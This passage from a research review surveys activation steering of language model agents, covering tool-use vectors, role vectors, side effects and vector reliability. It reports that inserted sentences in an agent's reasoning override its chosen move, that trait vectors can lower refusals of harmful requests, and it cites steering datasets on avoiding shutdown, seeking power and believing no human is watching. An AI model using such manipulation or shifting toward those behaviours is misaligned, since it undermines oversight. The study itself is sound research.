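Arghal and colleagues also moved the goal or the agent in a copy of the grid, then copied activations from one run into the other. This affected the model's choice of move only when they copied all layers at once, at either the grid's tokens or the last token before the action. Copying every layer at the grid's tokens comes close to showing the model the other grid. Changing the text was a much easier way to redirect the agent. When they swapped start and goal in the prompt, the agent walked the other way.

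### Reading a decision and changing it

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to change the same model's moves directly. They used one 9 × 9 grid in which the agent had to fetch a key and open a door to reach the goal. At each step the model received the grid and whether it held the key, but not its earlier moves.

Part of the study measures whether the agent acts on what it seems to know. Probes estimate a belief $\hat q$, which gives a probability to every possible state $s$, and a second model estimates from the agent's choices how much it values each state, $g(s)$. If action $a$ leads from $s$ to $T(s,a)$, the belief–action gap is

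$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \hat q}\big[g(T(s,a'))\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \hat q}\big[g(T(s,a))\big]$$

In a constructed example, the best move has an expected value of 3.95 and the agent's move has 2.47, a gap of 1.48. Over 3,194 real decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to answer immediately and 0.268 after it had reasoned. After reasoning, the model's actions fit its estimated values better, but the probes located the agent less precisely, so the model did not have a more precise representation of its position. The exact gap sizes are not very reliable, because the value model predicted only 29.2% of new actions before reasoning and 45.2% after, with four actions to choose from.

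The researchers tracked how a decision formed by cutting the reasoning off at many points and making the model choose a move immediately. The probability of the move it eventually made averaged 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 in the last quarter. The leading move changed six times on average before it settled, typically about halfway through the reasoning.

Activations from the last 12 tokens before such a cut show how decided the model is. Okcu and colleagues scored this from 0, when all four moves are equally likely, to 1, when one is certain. A nonlinear probe's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the score. Some of this reflects progress through the text, since a predictor based on the length of the reasoning reached 0.64. The researchers then intervened and recorded how often the model's forced choice became the intended move:

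| Intervention | Intended move |
|---|---|
| Add a direction associated with an action | 3.6% |
| Add a random vector of the same size | 3.6% |
| Copy a few dimensions from another decision's activations | 0% |
| Copy the whole 12-token state | 20.8% |
| Insert a sentence, confidence 0.95 or higher | 62.5% |
| Insert a sentence, confidence 0.85 to 0.95 | 90.0% |
| Insert a sentence, confidence 0.70 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
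| Insert a sentence, confidence below 0.70 | 100% |

"Confidence" is the probability the model gave, just before the insertion, to the move it eventually made in the original run. The inserted sentence stated that a second look at the grid showed that another move was correct. A neutral sentence changed the move in only 9.6% of cases, so the content of the inserted sentence mattered.

Reasoning could even affect the model's choice of move more than the grid did. When Okcu and colleagues gave the model the grid from one decision and the reasoning from another, it assigned a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that the borrowed reasoning had led to, and 0.13 to 0.17 to the move from the decision that the grid came from. Telling the model to disregard the mismatched reasoning restored the intended move in only 1.0% of cases.

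These results show how written reasoning can override an activation edit, but the comparison favours text in two ways. The sentence always named the move already in second place. It also came directly before the forced answer, while the activation edits changed about 12 tokens and left the rest of the reasoning, often around a thousand tokens, available to later layers. By contrast, Gilg and colleagues' preference vector, which could reverse choices between tasks in Gemma, acted on the descriptions of the options. The 0.77 and the 3.6% also concern different things, since the probe measured how decided the model was and the edit was meant to change which move it chose.

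Okcu and colleagues limit their negative result to the layers, directions and edits they tested. They had no vector known to steer this model, which they could have used to check that their procedure was able to detect an effect. They do not conclude that the model ignores the information in these activations, and they note that a deterministic grid world is a narrow setting. They scored every intervention on one forced move, so even the successful sentence may not have changed where the agent would have ended up.

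### Tools and roles

Steering has had clearer effects on agents' habits. Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*, wanted to stop models from calling tools they didn't need. They had the models begin every turn with a heading such as "Reasoning", "Code", "Search" or "AskUser". Their vector is the average activation at the marker of a "Reasoning" heading minus the average at a tool's heading. They added it only when the model was about to choose its next heading, which avoids disturbing the rest of the text. The baseline was the same model with the tools described in its prompt. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

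| Task | Tool calls per question | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1.93 → 0.35 | 51.0 → 48.3 |
| Questions about current facts | 2.05 → 1.50 | 56.0 → 45.0 |
| Vague requests that call for questions to the user | 3.77 → 1.32 | 70.2 → 55.2 |

This vector suppressed necessary calls as well as needless ones, so it changed a habit rather than a goal. An agent that aimed to answer correctly with as few calls as possible would have dropped only the needless ones. In another model, Mistral-Nemo, the score on current facts fell from 59 to 47 even though the number of calls stayed the same, which suggests that the vector also did other damage.

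The study found another case in which the best direction for reading was not the best for steering. In Llama-3.1-70B, a linear probe distinguished "Code" from "Reasoning" headings perfectly on held-out examples. Steering with the probe's direction reduced tool calls to 1.24 per mathematics problem, while steering with the plain difference of averages reduced them to 0.24.

A vector can influence which tool a model calls as well as whether it calls one. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) takes the difference between the average activations for two tools and adds it to the model's activations. Across eight models, this switched the call to the intended tool in 56 to 78% of held-out pairs, whereas the unsteered models almost never named that tool. Such a vector might make the wedding agent create a calendar entry instead of emailing a hall, which would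 change how it pursues its goal, often for the worse.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your Own Role*, steered teams of agents that write software together. Each agent has a role, but a code reviewer, for instance, may start rewriting the program when it should only comment. For each role $r$, the researchers averaged the difference in activations with and without the role's instruction, which gives a vector $v_r$. A probe estimates the probability $p$ that the agent is overstepping, and at each token the method adds

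$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\, p\, v_r$$

An agent that keeps to its role is therefore left almost undisturbed. The table gives results for ChatDev, a system of such agents, running on Qwen2.5-7B. Overstepping is the share of tasks in which at least one agent did another's work, as judged by GPT-4o:

| Method | Overstepping | Quality of the software |
|---|---|---|
| Role instructions only | 42.7% | 0.755 |
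| Examples added to the prompt | 25.9% | 0.813 |
| Judge each reply and regenerate it if necessary | 15.3% | 0.811 |
| Fine-tuning | 11.5% | 0.830 |
| Role vector, adjusted strength | 7.8% | 0.838 |
| Role vector, constant strength | 5.9% | 0.821 |

Constant steering reduced overstepping the most but occasionally produced meaningless text. Average time per task fell from 341 to 211 seconds with the adjusted vector. Yang and colleagues built the vectors and probes on a different set of programming tasks, so the effect carried over to new tasks of the same general kind.

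This is good evidence that a vector can influence an agent's behavior throughout a long exchange. But the vector comes from an instruction already in the agent's prompt, and it makes the agent follow that instruction more closely. The team still builds the program the user asked for, but the agents divide the work differently, which is closer to a change of habit than a change of goal.

### Vectors from successful and failed attempts

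If an agent has succeeded at some tasks and failed at others, the difference in its activations might contain something about how to succeed. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Procedural Memory*, tested this on household chores described in text, online shopping, science experiments and simple grid worlds. For each new task, their method retrieves similar past tasks and builds a vector from them. It contrasts successful attempts with failed ones or, where a task has no successes, the useful steps of a failed attempt with its repeated and invalid ones. The method then adds the vector at every token. Average scores over the four benchmarks were:

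| Method | MiniCPM3-4B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory of past tasks | 22.6 | 28.1 | 30.6 |
| One fixed vector, computed as in CAA | 18.6 | 16.8 | 22.8 |
| Vector from similar tasks | 28.9 | 31.4 | 36.3 |
| Written workflows in the prompt | 32.7 | 34.2 | 37.9 |
| Vector and workflows together | 34.5 | 37.6 | 41.9 |

The fixed vector lowered average performance in all three models, as one would expect if different tasks need different steering. Written workflows did better on average than the task-specific vectors, and combining the two did best. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the workflow supplies the steps and the vector helps the agent keep to them.

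In *REVEAL*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2026) used attempts by a stronger model, GPT-5.6-sol, to steer smaller ones. They replayed the text of its successful and failed attempts through the smaller model and matched similar moments from the two. Their vector is the average difference in how the activations shift between receiving feedback and responding to it. They added the vector just once before each response. One benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.1, has 89 tasks that an agent carries out at a command line:

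| Model | Unsteered | Prompt on using feedback | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33.7% | 34.8% | 39.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 20.2% | 14.6% | 25.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.4% | 6.7% | 10.1% |

Steering raised scores on 500 difficult academic questions by 3.4 to 4.2 percentage points. In one counting task, unsteered Qwen identified an ambiguity but still gave its first total, while the steered model compared the alternatives and found the right one.

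The gains are small in absolute terms. GPT-OSS-20B solved nine of the 89 tasks with steering, up from three. Du and colleagues also built the vectors from attempts at tasks in the same set they used for testing, so some of the improvement may be specific to those tasks. Still, steering helped all three models on both benchmarks, including the one on which Okcu and colleagues' action direction had no effect, perhaps because it is easier to make a model a little more careful than to make it choose a particular move.

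Steering has produced gains of a similar size in coding agents. TACT is a 2026 steering method meant to reduce overthinking and hasty action in these agents. *Optimistic Online Learning for Coding Agents with Aggregate Feedback* (2026) found that TACT improved results by 2 to 7% over the unsteered agent.

All these vectors improve competence at a goal that the prompt supplies. In the Terminal-Bench experiment, a single vector was used for 89 tasks with different goals, so it can't have contained any one of them. A vector for a goal would need a different contrast, such as between successful attempts to arrange weddings and equally successful attempts to arrange conferences. Skill would then largely cancel out, as the shared question does in CAA, and the difference would have more to do with the outcome, though the resulting vector might still mostly contain the topic.

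### Messages from a second model

An agent can also receive its corrections as text. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, measured how the effect of one inserted message varies with its position in a task. They took 1,864 attempts by two models, inserted advice or a corrected action at every step but the last, one step at a time, and let the agent finish from there. This produced about 82,000 continuations. On attempts at app-based tasks that would have succeeded without a message, inserting one at a random step lowered the success rate. Depending on the kind of message, the average drop was up to 14 percentage points for Gemma-4-31B and up to 32 for Qwen3.6-35B.

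The timing of an intervention therefore matters, and adding a vector at every step doesn't take this into account. The models' uncertainty helped identify attempts that were going to fail, but was a poor guide to the step at which help would be useful. The best single measure of uncertainty had a median rank correlation of only 0.15 with the benefit of one kind of message at each step. Li and colleagues trained a monitor on the measured outcomes and limited how often it disturbed successful attempts. Across 12 settings, the monitor raised scores by an average of 7.8 points over agents left alone.

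Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, trained a supervisor that reads the goal and the agent's progress, decides whether to step in and writes the correction. They trained it by reinforcement learning on the results of the tasks it supervised. The agent searched for answers to factual questions, and its score measured how closely its answers overlapped with the correct ones:

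| System | Unsupervised | Untrained supervisor | Trained supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 42.7 | 44.5 | 49.4 |
| Team of five roles, supervised at every handoff | 42.5 | 35.3 | 47.8 |

The trained supervisor intervened about once per task with one agent. It also improved agents built on three other models without further training. The agents' goal stayed the same and they became better at reaching it, as with the vectors from past attempts.

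### Stated goals and drift

Shen and colleagues designed their supervisor to counter goal drift, in which a temporary subgoal displaces the overall goal. In one of their examples, an agent's first search finds the actress it needs for the next part of a question, but the agent then searches three more times for information about the same film. In another, an agent whose role is to check answers keeps rejecting ones that are good enough. Each action seems reasonable for the subgoal, and the prompt still states the original goal.

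A goal in the prompt has to compete with a growing amount of later text, and Okcu and colleagues' experiments show how strongly such text can influence the next move. An experimenter can instead add a vector with the same strength at every step, but this doesn't guarantee that the agent's goal stays the same. A vector that makes an agent search more would worsen the drift in the film example, and one that makes it search less would hurt whenever the answer is still missing. When the goal is in the prompt, the model works out from it whether to search more or less. A goal stated in text was also enough to get Arghal and colleagues' agent past a locked door. None of the vectors tried on these agents has made one find a new route to a different outcome in this way.

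How much agents drift is less clear. Shen and colleagues report final scores and numbers of turns, but these don't show why an agent repeats a search. It may have lost track of its goal, or it may just not have noticed that it had the answer. Okcu and colleagues' method of interrupting an agent could be adapted to measure drift more directly. After every tenth message, an experimenter could pause a copy of the wedding agent and offer it the last hall for either the wedding or the conference. If a growing share of copies chose the conference, the agent's choice would be drifting. The experimenter could also remind one group of agents of the goal and steer another with a vector, to see which method keeps the choice steady and whether the agents still arrange the wedding.

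## Side effects and loss of capability

When Turner and colleagues introduced activation addition, they also tested whether it reduced GPT-2-XL's factual recall. They ran the model with and without the wedding vector on 29,774 prompts from ConceptNet, a general-knowledge test in which the model has to supply a missing fact. The correct word appeared among the model's top guesses about equally often in both cases.

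Fluency declined more. In the test where models had to reverse the sentiment of film reviews, the vector multiplied the perplexity of the continuations by 1.5 to 3. For example, perplexity rose from about 9 to 24 when OPT turned praise into criticism. Part of this increase may come from the task itself, since a review that changes sentiment halfway is hard to predict.

### Why factual recall is a poor test of planning

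A plan takes hundreds of predictions, each depending on text the model wrote under steering, while a recall question takes only one. So the wedding agent could still know the capital of France but lose track of which halls have refused.

Bhandari and Wade (2026), in *Steering Under Compression*, steered models of 7 to 9 billion parameters by adding a vector only at the latest token, so it acts each time the model writes a new one. On MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, the model answers each question in a single pass through the network. The vector therefore acted only once per question, and accuracy stayed flat at every strength. When they steered all the tokens, accuracy fell from 80% to 36%. The flat scores came from the test's format and did not show that the models were robust, so they switched to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems where the model writes out its working and the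 vector acts throughout.

Recall and reasoning can also fail separately. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) steers models to judge arguments by their logical form instead of by how believable they sound. Strong steering sharply lowered accuracy on factual questions, while performance on formal logic often held up better. The loss of factual accuracy is expected in this case because the steering suppresses content. But another vector might impair reasoning more than recall, and a recall test would miss that damage.

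### How strength erodes quality

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, model the trade-off between strength and quality. They separate preference, which is the model's leaning towards a concept, from utility, which is its ability to write a coherent and relevant answer whatever the leaning. A readable restaurant review has high utility whether it praises the food or condemns it. If $A_p$ is an answer to the question $q$ that expresses the concept, then

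$$P(A_p \mid q) = P(\text{usable} \mid q)\; P(\text{leans towards the concept} \mid q)$$

Their explanation is that a trained model's activations stay within a limited region, and its later layers can reliably read only activations near that region. Adding a vector moves the activations along a straight line, which eventually leaves the region. For positive strengths $m$, the validity of the activations is

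$$D(m) = \left(1 + \frac{(m - m_0)^2}{L}\right)^{-k}$$

where $m_0$ is the strength at which the line meets the region, and $L$ and $k$ set how soon and how steeply validity falls. Negative strengths have their own constants. The two log-odds are then

$$\text{preference: } (\alpha m + \beta)\,D(m) + b, \qquad \text{utility: } \beta_u\,D(m) + b_u$$

Only preference has a term that grows with $m$. While $D$ is close to 1, the log-odds of preference follow the straight line that Bigelow and colleagues found. At large strengths, the log-odds depart from that line because $D$ decays.

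The following curve uses invented constants ($m_0 = 0$, $L = 100$, $k = 1$, $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = -2$, $b = 0$, $\beta_u = 6$, $b_u = -3$):

| Strength | Validity | Leans towards the concept | Usable | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 12% | 95% | 11% |
| 2 | 0.96 | 50% | 94% | 47% |
| 5 | 0.80 | 92% | 86% | 79% |
| 10 | 0.50 | 98% | 50% | 49% |
| 30 | 0.10 | 94% | 8% | 8% |

At a steering strength of 2, nearly all the change is in preference. At 5, utility has started to fall, but the gain in preference outweighs the loss. At 10, preference is near its maximum and half the answers are useless. At 30, the later layers can hardly process the activations, and preference has also begun to fall.

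Xu and colleagues fitted these curves to Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B on questions about psychopathy and power seeking, among other concepts. The curves explained more than 95% of the variation in most settings. However, a formula with this many constants can fit many smooth shapes, so the close fit is better evidence that the curves describe the data than that the proposed explanation is correct. Their measure of utility is also narrow. It adds up the probabilities of two reference answers, so a sensible answer in different words counts as a loss. They worked mainly on attributes and left multi-turn reasoning largely unexplored, so the curves don't show the steering strength at which an agent stops planning well.

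### Keeping activations in their usual range

If the damage comes from leaving the usual region, a method could stop pushing at its edge. Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, do this separately for each token. They collect activations from prompts where the model already shows the desired behaviour and measure how far each lies from the centre of the group, allowing for the wider spread in some directions. The distance that covers 95% of them becomes the limit $\epsilon$. For an activation $h$ and a vector $v$, the method then picks the largest strength that respects it:

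$$\alpha = \max\{\alpha : d(h + \alpha v) \le \epsilon\}$$

If the line never comes within the limit, the method uses the strength that brings the activation closest.

Vogels and colleagues compared this with CAA and with MERA, which sets the strength from a probe's estimate of the model's error. They used three sets of open-ended questions and six models. Averaged over the models, the results were:

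| Method | Net share of unwanted answers corrected | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution steering | 0.55 | 4.7 |
| CAA, strength 1 | 0.32 | 4.3 |
| CAA, strength 1.5 | 0.27 | 4.6 |
| MERA | 0.18 | 7.7 |

With the limit, steering gave much more control than CAA for a small loss of fluency. Under MERA, which had no such limit, Gemma-2-2B gave one answer of four ordinary words followed by fragments such as "here" and "for the". Low perplexity shows only that a text is plausible, so these figures don't establish whether the models kept their other abilities.

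*The Assistant Axis* (2026) caps activations along a direction linked to the default assistant persona, at every token, and measures the effect on instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Some settings slightly improved the scores, and the best setting reduced harmful answers by about 60% with little loss on the four benchmarks. The researchers picked that setting partly because its scores held up, so the true loss may be a little larger.

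Steering only selected tokens can still reduce capability if the threshold for selecting them is in the wrong place. One method in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* steers only tokens that fall short of an honesty boundary. In Llama-3.3-70B, neutral tokens also fell short, so the method steered harmless text that needed no correction, and the MMLU score dropped by 16 points. Another method in the same paper stayed within about 3 points of the unsteered model. *Angular Steering* (2025) rotates the activations instead of adding to them. Models largely kept their accuracy at every angle, though smaller models lost some over a range of angles.

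### Costs on summaries and mathematics

*Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2025) tested steering on thirteen models, from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, as they summarised chats, news articles and scientific papers. Vectors computed from 100 contrast pairs could control a summary's topic, sentiment and readability. Quality fell above a steering strength of about 2. The models first invented facts that suited the vector, such as happy events not in the source, and at still higher strengths they repeated words associated with the vector. They invented facts much more often when steered for sentiment than for readability. Larger models withstood strong steering better.

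The first stage is more worrying for an agent. If the agent writes "the hall has confirmed" when no hall has replied, that sentence stays in its context and it stops looking for a hall.

When Braun and colleagues steered only the tokens whose activations did not already resemble the desired text, quality improved, but the vector's effect weakened.

Bhandari and Wade compared models' accuracy in mathematics at matched effect, usually at the steering strength that gave half of a sentiment vector's largest effect. Steering at these strengths lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 2 to 5 percentage points in three models. They accepted a level of effect only if the loss was less than 10 points, so their results could not include a loss of 10 points or more. Even a small loss adds up over a long task, as in the earlier example of thirty messages.

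Steering the length of the models' reasoning also caused damage, which came suddenly. Qwen2.5-7B's typical answer grew smoothly from 203 to 258 tokens as the strength rose to 40, but at 60 and above the model began to run on without stopping. When steered toward shorter reasoning, the four models shortened their answers by at most 12 to 30% before they wrote nothing. Mistral-7B had a safe range of only −4 to +4. An experimenter who tests only a few moderate strengths could easily see gradual change and miss the sudden failure.

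### Behaviours nobody meant to steer

A steering vector can leave a model's abilities intact and still change its behaviour in unintended ways. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three models. Side effects were widespread and often asymmetric. For example, steering behaviour A could strengthen B even though steering B weakened A. Braun and colleagues saw a simple case of asymmetry in Qwen's summaries. Steering towards toxicity made the sentiment more negative, since abusive text is rarely cheerful, but steering sentiment left toxicity almost unchanged, since text can be gloomy without being abusive.

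In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) audited CAA in six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, using vectors for traits with no explicit connection to refusal. The vectors nevertheless changed how often the models refused harmful requests, and some also changed how often they refused harmless ones. Whether refusals rose or fell depended on the trait, and the trait's name did not always predict which. In all but the smallest model, the changes closely followed the overlap between the trait's vector and a direction that controls refusal. Removing the overlap reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

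Overlap between vectors is generally a much weaker guide to side effects, explaining at most 23% of them across the 67 behaviours. Refusal may be unusual in depending so heavily on one direction. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* reports that a different method can rank likely side effects before anyone applies the vector, which would help an experimenter decide what to measure.

In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that weak steering sometimes improved scores on unrelated tests. Reversing the vector removed the gains or turned them into losses, so the gains came from the vector's particular direction and not from small disturbances in general.

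### Compared with prompting and fine-tuning

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, made the first large comparison of these methods. They had Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters express 500 concepts while following ordinary instructions. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the concept, for relevance to the instruction and for fluency, and the overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

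$$O = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5 overall, and a zero on any rating makes the overall score zero. A vector therefore scores zero on an answer that mentions the concept in every line but ignores the question.

Prompting averaged 0.89. Full fine-tuning scored 0.68 on the smaller model, and LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute, averaged 0.62 across both models. ReFT-r1, which adds a vector trained on examples, scored 0.54, the highest of the vector methods. A vector computed as a plain difference of averages scored 0.24, and sparse-autoencoder features scored 0.17. With every vector method, increasing the strength made responses less relevant to the instruction.

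Later work has narrowed the gap. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) nearly tripled the score for sparse autoencoders by choosing features for their effect on the output. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) introduced PSR, a method that imitates how a prompt changes activations and varies the steering strength from token to token. One version, A-PSR, beats prompting on AxBench's own scores.

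Yang and colleagues then tested 23 methods on a wider set of side effects, including mathematics, knowledge, bias and truthfulness. On both Gemma-2 models, no activation method expressed the concept more strongly than a good prompt without also doing more damage overall. The pattern already appears in three of their ratings for the smaller model, each on a scale from 0 to 2:

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
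|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Difference of averages | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

A-PSR is worth using despite its drawbacks when a prompt can't make the model express a concept strongly enough. Most of the experiments on goals are based on the difference of averages, which gives the least control in this comparison and reduces fluency the most.

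These are small models from 2024, and the ranking depends on the task. In *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Gemma-2-9B scored 98.3 on English logic problems when steered, compared with 98.8 when fine-tuned and 69.9 when prompted to reason step by step. Braun and colleagues found that steering controlled small models better than prompts did, that prompts worked about as well as steering in larger models, and that prompts hardly affected quality. Using both gave the best balance between control and quality. With a suitable prompt, a steering strength of 0.5 changed the sentiment of Gemma 12B's output as much as a strength of about 1.5 did without one.

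### Damage that looks like a new goal

If the wedding agent usually books the last hall for the conference, damage that makes it choose at random will increase its bookings for the wedding. A side effect on refusals could have a similar result, because an agent that starts declining parts of its conference work would seem to have dropped the conference as a goal.

How can an experimenter tell damage from a change of goal? One way is to add a task that neither goal favours, such as arranging a birthday party when no other event needs the hall. With invented numbers, the results might be:

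| Agent | Books conference | Books wedding | Books neither | Arranges the party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 90% | 5% | 5% | 95% |
| Steered and damaged | 40% | 35% | 25% | 50% |
| Steered to a new goal | 5% | 85% | 10% | 93% |

In the second row, wedding bookings have risen sevenfold, but the agent can no longer arrange a party reliably, so the rise may be due to damage. In the third row, the agent arranges parties as well as before, so damage can't explain its new choice.

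Real results will often fall between these rows, with some damage and some shift. The experimenter then needs a second vector that does equal damage without steering the agent toward the wedding. Yang and colleagues build a suitable one by shuffling the labels on their training examples before taking the difference of averages. Vectors of equal size can do very different amounts of damage, so the experimenter should adjust the shuffled vector's strength until the agent fails at the party as often as it does with the real vector, and then compare the bookings. If the shuffled vector also raises wedding bookings to 35%, damage accounts for the entire shift. The party should take about as many messages as the other two events, since a shorter task could hide the damage, as MMLU did.

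## Where steering fails outside the conditions it was built for

A developer builds a steering vector from one set of inputs and uses it on others, where the wording, the instructions or the whole task may have changed. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested how well vectors work after such changes and found that they often fail even on new inputs of the same kind as those used to build them.

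### Inputs that move the wrong way

Tan and colleagues computed CAA vectors for 40 behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. Most of the behaviours come from a collection of questions written by a language model, with about 1,000 questions for each behaviour. Each question has two answers, one of which matches the behaviour. They used 40% of the questions to build the vector, 10% to choose the layer and the rest to test the vector.

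Their measure starts from the scores $z$ that the model gives to the two answer tokens:

$$m = z_{\text{match}} - z_{\text{other}}$$

$m$ is the log-odds of the matching answer against the other one. Steerability is the rise in $m$ for each unit of steering strength, given by the slope of a straight line fitted to measurements at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5.

An average slope can hide failures. Suppose that, as the strength goes from −1 to 1, a vector raises $m$ from −2 to 2 on one question and lowers it from 1 to 0 on another. The slopes are 2 and −0.5, which average 0.75, so the vector seems to work even though it moves $m$ the wrong way on the second question.

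Every behaviour had some questions with a negative slope, meaning that steering moved them the wrong way, and for several behaviours the share was almost half. For some behaviours the slopes formed two separate clusters, one of them sometimes below zero. This suggests that the vector pushed two groups of questions in opposite directions, rather than having only small, random effects, which would also move about half the questions the wrong way. A new search on the worst behaviours found the same best layers, so a badly chosen layer doesn't explain the failures.

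About ten of the behaviours concern aims. They include accepting a new goal (in three versions, with a more harmless, neutral or more dangerous goal), avoiding shutdown, seeking power, seeking wealth and preferring immediate rewards. Accepting a neutral new goal was among the easiest to steer, with slopes in a single cluster around a high value. Preferring immediate rewards was among the harder ones, and its slopes formed two clusters, which fits the inconsistent results Panickssery and colleagues got for the same behaviour. The questions may partly explain the difference. Accepting a new goal always requires the model to consent to something, whereas impatient answers have less in common.

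How well a vector worked also depended on the form of the answer. Tan and colleagues had balanced the training questions so that the matching answer was A as often as B, and "yes" as often as "no". Yet the vector for accepting a neutral goal worked better when the matching answer was B, and a vector for self-awareness worked better when it was A. The form of the answer explained much of the variation between questions for some behaviours, but left most of it unexplained for others.

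### Changed instructions

Tan and colleagues then changed the prompts. For a behaviour such as believing that no human is watching, they told the model that it held either this belief or the opposite one. They put this sentence in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, or at the start of the user's message. They extracted some vectors using the standard prompt. They extracted others using a system prompt that encouraged the behaviour and applied them where the user's message discouraged it, or the reverse.

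Behaviours that steered well under the original prompt mostly steered well under the new one. The rank correlation was 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. On average, though, the vectors worked less well after the change, especially in Qwen. To separate a poor vector from a setting in which any vector would struggle, Tan and colleagues divided the steerability $s$ of a vector from setting $A$, used in setting $B$, by that of a vector built in $B$:

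$$s_{\text{rel}} = \frac{s(v_A, B)}{s(v_B, B)}$$

A ratio of 0.5 means the imported vector has half the effect of a local one. The ratio tended to be lower when the unsteered model behaved more differently under the two prompts (rank correlations of −0.26 in Llama and −0.46 in Qwen). The relationship is weak, but it is a problem for developers, who most need steering where a model doesn't already behave as they want.

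These changes were also mild, since the test questions stayed the same. Building a vector from emails about halls and then using it on a budget spreadsheet would be a much larger change.

### The geometry of a reliable vector

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for the cause in the activations that produce the vector. They used 36 of the same behaviours in Llama 2 and tried seven kinds of training prompt, with and without instructions, worked examples and a prefilled answer. Every kind moved answers in the intended direction on average, but moved them the wrong way on 29 to 43% of inputs. For individual behaviours, that share ranged from 3% to 50%. The vectors from different kinds of prompt pointed in quite different directions, but a behaviour that was hard to steer with one kind was usually hard to steer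 with the others.

Two properties of the training activations predicted which behaviours would steer reliably. Let $\Delta_i$ be the difference in activations for contrast pair $i$, and $s$ the average of these differences, which is the steering vector. Directional agreement is the average cosine similarity between the two:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\Delta_i \cdot s}{\lVert \Delta_i \rVert\,\lVert s \rVert}$$

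Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Separability measures how far apart the activations with and without the behaviour lie along the steering vector, relative to their spread:

$$d' = \frac{|\mu_+ - \mu_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)}}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of each group along that line. The following example has invented activations with only two entries. Each arrow runs from the activation without the behaviour to the one with it:

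| | Good vector | Bad vector |
|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | (0, 0) → (4, 1) | (1, 0) → (2, 4) |
| Pair 2 | (1, 2) → (5, 1) | (2, 5) → (3, 1) |
| Pair 3 | (0, 1) → (5, 1) | (0, 2) → (4, 2) |
| Pair 4 | (1, 3) → (4, 3) | (3, 3) → (1, 3) |
| Steering vector | (4, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Directional agreement | 0.99 | 0.12 |
| Separability $d'$ | 8.0 | 0.9 |

Adding (4, 0) to any starting point in the left column gives a point close to the end of its arrow. In the right column, the differences mostly cancel when averaged, and the short vector that remains fits only pair 3. It moves pair 4 from 3 to 4 along the first axis, away from the behaviour, which lies at 1.

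Cancellation also appears in the real data. In Braun's longer study, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, individual differences were on average about twice as long as the steering vector for the most steerable behaviours and more than four times as long for the least steerable.

However, close agreement among the differences does not always mean that steering will be reliable. Adding an instruction to the training prompts made the differences agree much more closely, and ten pairs then gave nearly the same vector as 500, but steering was no more reliable. The instruction itself probably added much the same difference to every pair, so high agreement may reflect something the pairs share other than the behaviour.

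*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) extended the comparison to six newer models and 38 datasets. Its best predictor of steerability was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the steering vector divided by the total variance within the two groups. In the example above, this ratio is 6.4 for the good vector and 0.14 for the bad one. Across models, datasets and layers, the ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability.

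They also made artificial activations with a known feature direction, and the ratio closely tracked how well the computed vector matched that direction (rank correlation of 0.91). This supports the idea that unreliable vectors often miss the direction they are meant to capture, though the results from real models are only correlations.

A developer can compute any of these measures before steering, which makes them useful for rejecting bad vectors. But the researchers built and tested each vector on questions of the same kind, so a good score does not show that the vector will work on a different task.

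### Vectors that make reasoning more open

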